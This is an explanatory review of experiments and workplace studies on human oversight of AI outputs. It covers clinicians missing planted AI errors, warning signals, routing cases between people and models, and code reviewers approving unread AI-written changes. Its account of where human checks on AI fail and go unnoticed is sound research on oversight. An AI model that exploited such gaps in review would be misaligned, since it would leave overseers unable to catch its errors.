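The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany reviewed predictions from an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The system did not generate text.

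To collect real behaviour to predict, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, then decide how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. They used the results to build statistical models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

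Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The researchers also told them explicitly that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, while relying on the fair AI would not.

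The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This low figure explains why the Commission's EU Policy Lab could write in *Fair decision making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", then emphasise in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

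The AI's influence was weak but still changed who was chosen, in patterns visible only across multiple choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

The professionals may have noticed the bias and accepted the recommendations for the money. The experiment paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. The generic models also had higher reported accuracy (about 91%, compared with about 85%), though the researchers did not test them on separate data. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked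 for better guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that rewards good hires and says nothing about discrimination creates the same incentive to accept biased recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. However, their analysis found that those preferences influenced choices no more with an AI than without one, so the fair AI did not give the professionals a new way to discriminate.

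### Giving the machine too little weight

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not consistently improve them, because the radiologists made mistakes in combining the predictions with their own judgement.

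One mistake was to give the AI's prediction too little weight. Suppose a disease starts out 50% likely, and a radiologist's own reading would change that to 20% while the AI's would change it to 80%. If the two readings are equally reliable and rest on independent evidence, she should multiply their odds, 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, which gives 50%. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she arrives at 33% and may not order a further test when she should.

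The other mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent when it wasn't. If she and the AI both estimate 80%, multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94%. But both estimates come from the same image. If both are based on the same shadow and nothing else, the AI has added no evidence, and she should stay at 80%. Counting its agreement as new evidence makes her too confident. A caseworker who agrees with a draft after reading only the draft is in a similar position, since her opinion and the AI's come from the same text.

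Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people stop making these mistakes, cases should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

Another experiment found the opposite failure, in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists categorised 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

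Differences in study design may explain part of the contrast. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with a run of correct suggestions, each a finished answer that a reader could adopt. Agarwal and colleagues supplied probabilities, so readers still had to make a decision. People in the same profession can evidently trust a machine too much in one setting and too little in another, so neither tendency is a fixed trait, and an office can't correct the problem by telling everyone to be more sceptical.

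Physicians can also neglect generated text. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, although the model scored higher on its own.

An experiment that shows participants only wrong outputs can't detect whether they also reject correct ones. In the Greek study, a teacher who ignored every machine-generated mark would have looked like an excellent reviewer. In an office where 97% of drafts are correct, a reviewer with the same habit would waste most of her time and introduce new mistakes.

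### Do people and AI do better together?

The best-known attempt to combine such experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. When the AI alone outperformed people, keeping a person involved tended to reduce accuracy.

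Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy in decision tasks and showed gains in content creation, though far fewer experiments covered content creation. They also tended to gain when people working alone did better than the AI alone. This makes sense, because someone who knows a subject well is better able to recognise bad advice about it. An experienced caseworker who applies the allowance rules more accurately than the model may therefore improve accuracy, while a newcomer who applies them less accurately may reduce it.

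Most of the pooled experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI, and the average combines many different tasks, so it can't predict the result for a particular office. Later trials in medicine have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues found that physicians using the model did worse than the model alone, which fits the earlier pattern. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits with AI training or a more collaborative way of working.

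Those benefits are compatible with the losses in Pakistan. Training may help physicians use good advice without teaching them to recognise bad advice, so the value of the combination depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. Averaging results across good and bad advice hides the losses. Suppose assistance raises accuracy by five points when the AI is right and lowers it by 28 when it is wrong. At an error rate of 3%, the average gain is about four points, so the combination looks successful, even though the people who receive the wrong 3% are much worse off than if nobody had used the system.

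### How far the results carry over to daily work

Researchers use written cases because every participant sees the same facts and the right answer is clear. But participants can't ask follow-up questions. They may also take less care than at work because a wrong diagnosis harms no one, or more care because they know someone is studying them. Detection rates from written cases could therefore be lower or higher than in daily work. The copilot study tried to come closer to practice by having the AI make suggestions during a spoken, simulated consultation, while the doctor was still asking questions. It also found signs of over-reliance.

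*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. These results look more reassuring than those of the simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which up to nine of 20 physicians sent a wrong draft unedited. Clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they may choose to use only the drafts that look best. But the pilots measured use and edits, not errors that remained in the replies, and in the simulation, some physicians edited a draft but left its error in place.

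*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. The trial's researchers interpret this as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the doctors would have, whether or not they checked it. Only cases in which the chatbot was wrong could show whether doctors caught its errors.

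Planted errors solve that problem, but experiments need many of them to produce a result, so errors may be more common than in ordinary work. In the patient message study, four of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, the trial in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases for one group, and every mark in the Greek study was wrong. People miss more when targets are rare, so these experiments may overstate how many errors a caseworker would catch in an office where 1% or 3% of drafts are wrong. Researchers may also plant errors that are harder to see than the usual ones, which would offset this overstatement, or easier to see, which would add to it.

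In the trial in Pakistan, the researchers controlled the errors, so the result concerns how people respond to a wrong suggestion, whatever produced it. The age of the models therefore matters less than it might seem. A newer model would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or ChatGPT-4o, which are well behind today's systems, and its mistakes might be more or less convincing.

In the patient message study, 19 of 20 physicians sent at least one wrong reply. If those 20 were typical, the true share among all such physicians would very probably be at least 75%. This is enough to refute the claim that a doctor's check will reliably catch such errors, but it doesn't establish the detection rate for other doctors or other errors. Recruiting 2,000 physicians would not help much with other errors, because they would still be reviewing the same four mistakes.

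The larger experiments have precise results for narrower tasks. With 1,339 teachers, Goulas and colleagues could detect a difference of a third of a mark, but each teacher reviewed only one wrong grade. The experiment therefore can't show whether a teacher who had caught the algorithm grading too harshly ten times would start to check it more closely or would have stopped reading by then.

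## Experiments on what makes review work better

Detection rates depend partly on how an organisation arranges the review. Some researchers have tested different arrangements, such as adding a warning to the AI's answer or choosing which cases a person sees.

### A warning beside the answer

After the trial in Pakistan, in which wrong suggestions lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw a two-part warning.

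Qazi and colleagues set out their plan for the warning in the trial's registry entry. The top of the panel shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. A traffic light below this applies to the particular recommendation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange if it is higher but short of 100%. It is green only if all three models are completely confident.

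If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% turn the light red because they average 80%, even though two of the three models gave high ratings. At the same usual accuracy, the light is orange both for ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% and for three ratings of 86%. A physician therefore learns little from seeing orange, though the trial also displayed the rating as a number.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be slight, or nearly as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. If all of it did, scores on the three flawed cases rose by about 15 points. The trial also tested both parts of the warning together. If the reminder about accuracy produced most of the gain, an office could get most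 of the benefit from one fixed line of text and avoid three model queries per draft.

A warning signal can be wrong. A red light on a sound draft wastes the reviewer's time and may lead her to reject a correct answer. A reassuring light on a wrong draft is more dangerous, because it gives her a reason to relax. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers catch 40% of 300 wrong drafts a month without a signal. With one, they catch 60% of the wrong drafts that get a red light but only 20% of those that don't. If the light turns red for 70% of the wrong drafts, they catch 144 instead of 120. If it turns red for half of them, they still catch 120, and if it turns red for fewer than half, they catch fewer than they would without the signal.

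The trial may overstate how reliable the signal would be in an office, because the researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations. In daily work, the three models would have to detect mistakes that ChatGPT itself had made, and one of the three would be checking its own output. If all three had learned the same outdated income limit from their training text, they would approve it with high confidence.

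### Judging before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of conditions. Everyone judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong on about two of them. Some participants, chosen at random, answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden.

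The final answers were about equally accurate in either order. The differences were half a percentage point among the public and two points among physicians, and both could easily be due to chance.

The order seemed to matter more for how many people relied on the AI throughout. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the deferential share of the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in those who also read an explanation written by a language model. But each combination of the two orders and four kinds of explanation had only about 19 physicians, so that rise amounts to three or four people.

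The measure is also crude. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI's advice on both of the conditions it got wrong might still count as deferential if she couldn't have recognised either one herself.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in August 2026 by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The preprint's figures give weaker support for this than the wording suggests. Its abstract says that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy could still be equal. When the AI is right five times out of six, people who follow it can gain on most images what they lose on the rest.

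An office that wants to catch the rare wrong draft should care more about the loss than the average. But judging first uses much of the time the draft was meant to save, so it makes most sense for refusals and other letters that can do serious harm.

### Reasons and sources

An AI's reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by varying what accompanied the AI's answer. The table shows the change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points, from their unaided answers.

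| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A map of the image areas that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They still had the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence alone, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. That average is a poor guide for the benefits office, because caseworkers there already accept most correct drafts. Explanations have little room to help with those drafts and may mainly affect how caseworkers handle incorrect ones.

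A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the language model, GPT-4V, only wrote reasons for them afterwards. GPT-4V rarely invented a feature, and more often cited a real criterion that the image only partly met. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A caseworker faces the same difficulty when a draft quotes a real rule that doesn't quite fit the woman's household.

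Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and 320 medical students who did the same task did defer more often. But with accuracy of only 11.5%, the physicians had little to lose, so the result is weak evidence that experts can resist a bad explanation.

Explanations have also had mixed results in other medical research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Their effect may depend on their format. The trade report *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more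 likely to follow wrong suggestions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This supports giving reviewers the source instead of more reasoning. For example, the screen could show the current rule on income limits beside the sentence that relies on it, so the caseworker can compare the two in seconds.

The similar images in the skin experiment come closest to this idea, and they misled people somewhat more than an answer alone did. But the software had picked only images that shared the AI's diagnosis, so they could never contradict it. The office should therefore choose the rule by the letter's subject rather than let the model pick a passage that supports its draft.

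### Deciding which cases a person sees

All these remedies assume that a person looks at every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to decide which cases to automate, which to give to a person with the AI's help, and which to leave to a person alone. They tested it on fact-checking. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

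The method has five steps:

1. Calibrate the AI. The researchers grouped statements by the AI's raw score and counted how many in each group were true. After this correction, 70% of the statements rated 70% really are true.
2. Measure how well people do at each probability. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. This gives a curve, V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly when they see the probability x.
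3. Calculate how well the AI would do alone. If it answers "true" above 50% and "false" below, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. Compare the two at each probability, and automate where the AI alone does better.
5. Test the resulting policy on new people, in case they behave differently once the mix of cases changes.

At a displayed probability of 81%, for example, the AI alone would be right 81% of the time, and people were right about 79% of the time. At 50%, the AI alone would be right half the time, and people were right 62% of the time. The AI did better than people when the displayed probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the policy automates those statements and gives the rest to people.

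The shape of V also determines how much to tell people. The curve bends upwards, so people do at least as well, on average, with one statement marked 40% and another marked 60% as with two marked 50%. The best policy is therefore to show them the exact figure.

In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI working alone, which needed no participants.

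| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

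All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense, because the probability gives little information when the AI is unsure. The three levels worked as well as exact probabilities. That is mildly encouraging for traffic-light displays, though participants saw the levels as numbers, not colours.

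People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's evidence its proper weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier experiment instead underrated the AI and judged their own reading about right. An office needs to know whether its reviewers are misjudging the AI or themselves before it tells them to trust the AI more or less.

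#### A stronger model

The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. With Sol, the best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. If people saw Sol's probability but decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, so a rule that a person must always decide would add errors on this task.

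These figures are predictions that combine the new model's probabilities with the behaviour of people in 2024, who might respond differently to a stronger AI. Some of Sol's apparent errors also came from problems in the answer key. In a check of 20 disagreements, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label.

The percentages don't apply to benefit letters, because each letter contains many claims. The caseworker also has the file and knows the rules, whereas the participants were ordinary members of the public. The policy counts every mistake equally, although wrongly refusing the woman's allowance does far more harm than getting an opening time wrong. Automating a refusal would also make it a solely automated decision, which has legal consequences.

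The comparison is still useful. The office could check a sample of letters thoroughly, group them by subject, and count the errors in each group before and after ordinary review. If review makes no difference to letters about opening hours but halves the errors in letters about entitlements, the office should move caseworkers' time from the opening-hours letters to the entitlement letters.

### Training, feedback and time

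These experiments provide less evidence about training. Like the earlier trial in Pakistan, the warning trial had no untrained group for comparison, because Qazi and colleagues required every physician to have at least ten hours of training with language models.

Feedback is easier to study because a seeded error test can automatically show reviewers afterwards which errors they missed. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, yet Agarwal and colleagues found that learning had a minimal effect on their accuracy. This counts against feedback but doesn't settle the question, because every participant got feedback and the statements had little in common. By contrast, a caseworker who learns that she missed the new income limit can use that knowledge in other cases the same afternoon. In the visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people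 find rare ones but also led to more false alarms.

Neither physician trial compared different time limits. An office could test this by adding the same errors to two batches of drafts and giving reviewers three minutes per letter for one batch and six for the other. A rise in detection from 40% to 45% would probably not justify the extra time, but a rise to 80% might.

### Software as a second checker

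Software can also look for errors before or after a person does. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. No human reviewers took part, so the results cover only what the software found.

The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, but adding different models did. As with two human reviewers, a second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed.

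The systems still had weaknesses in common. All 11 in Litvak's results missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing even one of the same errors would have been about 1.5%. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems raised the question.

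Litvak did not count false alarms, though their number could determine whether such a tool is usable. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found about seven planted errors in each. The remaining comments may describe real flaws in the original papers or imaginary ones, and Litvak notes that models do raise illogical objections. If a checker attached even five doubtful comments to each letter, a caseworker with three minutes to review it would soon stop reading them.

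The detection rates depend on how difficult the errors are. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he wrote harder ones. He also used a language model to match comments to planted errors and verified only some of the matches. But he cites a similar test by a University of Chicago group on papers from eight fields, in which the best arrangement found 71.6% of the errors. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since reviewing a whole paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost about $50 per paper and found 57 errors, but it found more errors that every other system missed than any other system did.

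The benefits office has an advantage over Litvak's systems in finding omissions, because it can decide in advance what each kind of letter must contain. It can then ask software whether the letter tells the woman to report her son's income, gives the deadline and explains how to appeal, rather than just whether anything is missing. Such a list covers only omissions that somebody anticipated. It would not include her son's illness, which a caseworker would find only by reading the file.

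## How review works in organisations that use generative AI

Few workplaces test reviewers by planting errors in the outputs they check, so most of what researchers know about review at work comes from software logs, surveys and interviews. Logs show how many outputs people approved, edited or ignored, and how long they took, but seldom how many errors they missed, because nobody at work has a list of correct answers to compare against.

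### Who checks, and at what point

In *Beyond the Principle*, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) studied how eight organisations in regulated and unregulated settings put human-in-the-loop into practice. They found three recurring arrangements. In "AI recommendation", the AI produces an output and the person who wants to use it verifies it. In "AI-supported work", people do the core of the job and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints. In "AI-led workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions.

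The benefits office could have all three at once. A caseworker who asks a chatbot for the income limit and then looks it up herself is verifying a recommendation. If she decides the claim and uses the model to draft the letter, the AI is supporting her work. In an AI-led workflow, a system reads the application, requests missing payslips and stops for approval before paying anything.

Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement that organisations see as workable for it. They argue that applying the same oversight to every task fails, and they describe common failures when the arrangement doesn't suit the task. In the office, for example, if every employee had to verify the chatbot's answers, a newcomer would have to recognise a wrong income limit without knowing the right one. If a senior caseworker had to approve everything, replies about opening hours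 would wait in the same queue as refusals.

"Workable" describes review processes that organisations think they can run, but an approval gate can run smoothly without catching errors if the reviewer approves everything.

### Code review when output doubled

According to MIT Sloan, people who used to carry out a process by hand increasingly oversee AI that does it for them. The most detailed record of how this affects their workload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's logs for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

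The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges them into the product. The average active developer produced 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Part of the rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI alone increased output by about half.

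Whatever the cause, the number of changes per reviewer about doubled, because the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes.

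| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but they can't be distinguished in a log from approvals given without reading.

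Software took over much of the checking, with AI review tools covering about 19% of changes at the start of the period and 84% at the end. Late in the period, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This shortened the overall wait, but not the wait for changes that still received a human review with comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of those changes took more than 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

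The loss of scrutiny came mostly from the volume of code, and reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

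#### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

A manager at this company could have looked at two familiar figures and seen no problem. The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that ended up in the product, fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review itself has changed, because it would rise if reviewers approved everything without reading it. In the benefits office, the equivalent figure would be the share of drafts sent.

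Reverts are better evidence, because they happen after the change has taken effect. If careless review had let through much more broken code, developers would presumably have reverted more changes. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, so faults can increase without the revert rate rising. If 1% of changes are faulty and staff revert 60% of those, reverts make up 0.6% of all changes. If faults double to 2% and staff, who now read less of the code, revert only 30% of them, the figure is still 0.6%. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

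The data on bug fixes are ambiguous. With heavy AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for changes of all kinds. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of known faults, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than in the week after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier generally, not just fixing more bugs.

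This evidence suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain or faults that have yet to cause an incident. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less strain on reviewers.

An office that sends letters has even less information about its mistakes than an engineering team does. Engineers can see a crash and often undo the change that caused it, but a wrong letter may go unnoticed for a year.

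#### Open projects

Some public code repositories show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and that share barely changed over the period. The rate was typically lower for changes with a trace of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

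The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A small number of very prolific people whose changes get little review could produce that pattern. Review rates were lowest, at times below 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. But only about half of this group's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the people who now submit the most AI-written code were already working with less oversight than their colleagues.

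*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these changes through faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members of the project. The pattern was reversed for changes people made without AI. A second reader would probably help most with AI-assisted changes from contributors who don't own the code, because a maintainer who knows the code well is best placed to notice a plausible mistake in it.

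When AI reviews AI-written code, developers also have to check the AI's comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they verified whether AI comments on a change were valid. Between 39% and 46% had AI write review comments that they then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment by itself. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because they were already overloaded, but the survey's results do not support the idea that it removes the difficulty of reviewing a rising volume of code.

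### Drafts that clinicians rewrite or ignore

In early hospital pilots, by contrast, the system showed clinicians a draft reply to each patient message, and they could choose to start from the draft or from a blank page.

Clinicians who were given AI-drafted responses mostly wrote their own instead. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several live pilots with GPT-4. Average use of the drafts was 12% in one pilot, 17.5% in another and 20% in a third. In the second pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Use in that pilot later reached 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the original physicians. Nurses in another pilot liked the tool more than other staff did, so the addition of the nurses may account for much of the rise.

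These pilots did not reliably save time. In one, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading, did not change the time they spent replying and made their replies longer. In the pilot with 20% use, clinicians spent as long reading and writing as before but reported a lighter mental load and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing a draft feels easier than starting from an empty page. That is a real benefit, but it does not justify cutting staff in expectation of faster replies.

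In examples from the pilot with longer replies, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and changed its substance, which suggests they were checking the substance. A careful caseworker should do roughly the same with a letter about an allowance.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of problems in AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers took 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system, and built a tool that compares AI replies with real ones. The AI replies were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions.

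A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft reply said the medication might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether the patient might be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so someone checking it sentence by sentence could have approved it. The physician caught the problem because she was thinking about the patient's question as well as the draft.

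Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He thinks editing a draft may take longer than writing from scratch if three quarters of it has to change, and he guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30% needs changing. These are estimates from experience. The team measured how much drafts differed from what physicians would write, but has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing them.

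According to Dartmouth, adapting the AI to each physician's communication style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Less editing is welcome if fewer drafts are wrong, but a draft in the reviewer's own style may also be harder to read critically because it sounds like something she has already thought through. An office that adopts such a system should therefore test it with planted errors rather than treat a fall in edits as proof of quality.

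### Recruiters who read the top of the list

In recruitment, human review often fails for applicants ranked at the bottom. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Most of the tools it describes score and rank applicants, and some of these tools do so from written answers or interview transcripts. They are not necessarily generative AI, but a person reviewing their output is in much the same position as someone reviewing the output of generative AI.

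Employers generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose who went through to the next stage. Employers argued that this was meaningful human involvement in the legal sense. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* disagrees in part, because managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. They either rubber-stamped those candidates' scores or did not intervene.

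The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading each application for three minutes would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks for one person. Reading only the 300 highest-scoring applications would take 15 hours. Almost all the time the tool saves comes from leaving the other 9,700 unread, so the company can't save all that time and also give each rejected person a real review. The ICO saw this tension most clearly in rejections.

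Managers may discover that the tool ranked a weak candidate too high when that person does badly in the interview, but they never meet the good candidates it ranked too low. They therefore see only the errors that favour candidates, and may conclude that the tool is slightly too lenient when it is also wrongly rejecting people. Similarly, if caseworkers at the benefits office checked only the claims that the system proposed to pay, they would miss the claims it wrongly proposed to refuse.

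Many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not set up the legal safeguards for them. Many had also not fully assessed whether their processes were fair, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may well be more careful than others, and the regulator did not audit them. It also did not study outcomes for candidates, so the findings show where review was missing but not how many people missed out on a job they should have got.

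#### What organisations say about their own checks

Surveys are much more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what new guidance would cost and achieve, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these organisations, 84% say they check the AI's outputs, 67% report significant checking and 2% report no oversight.

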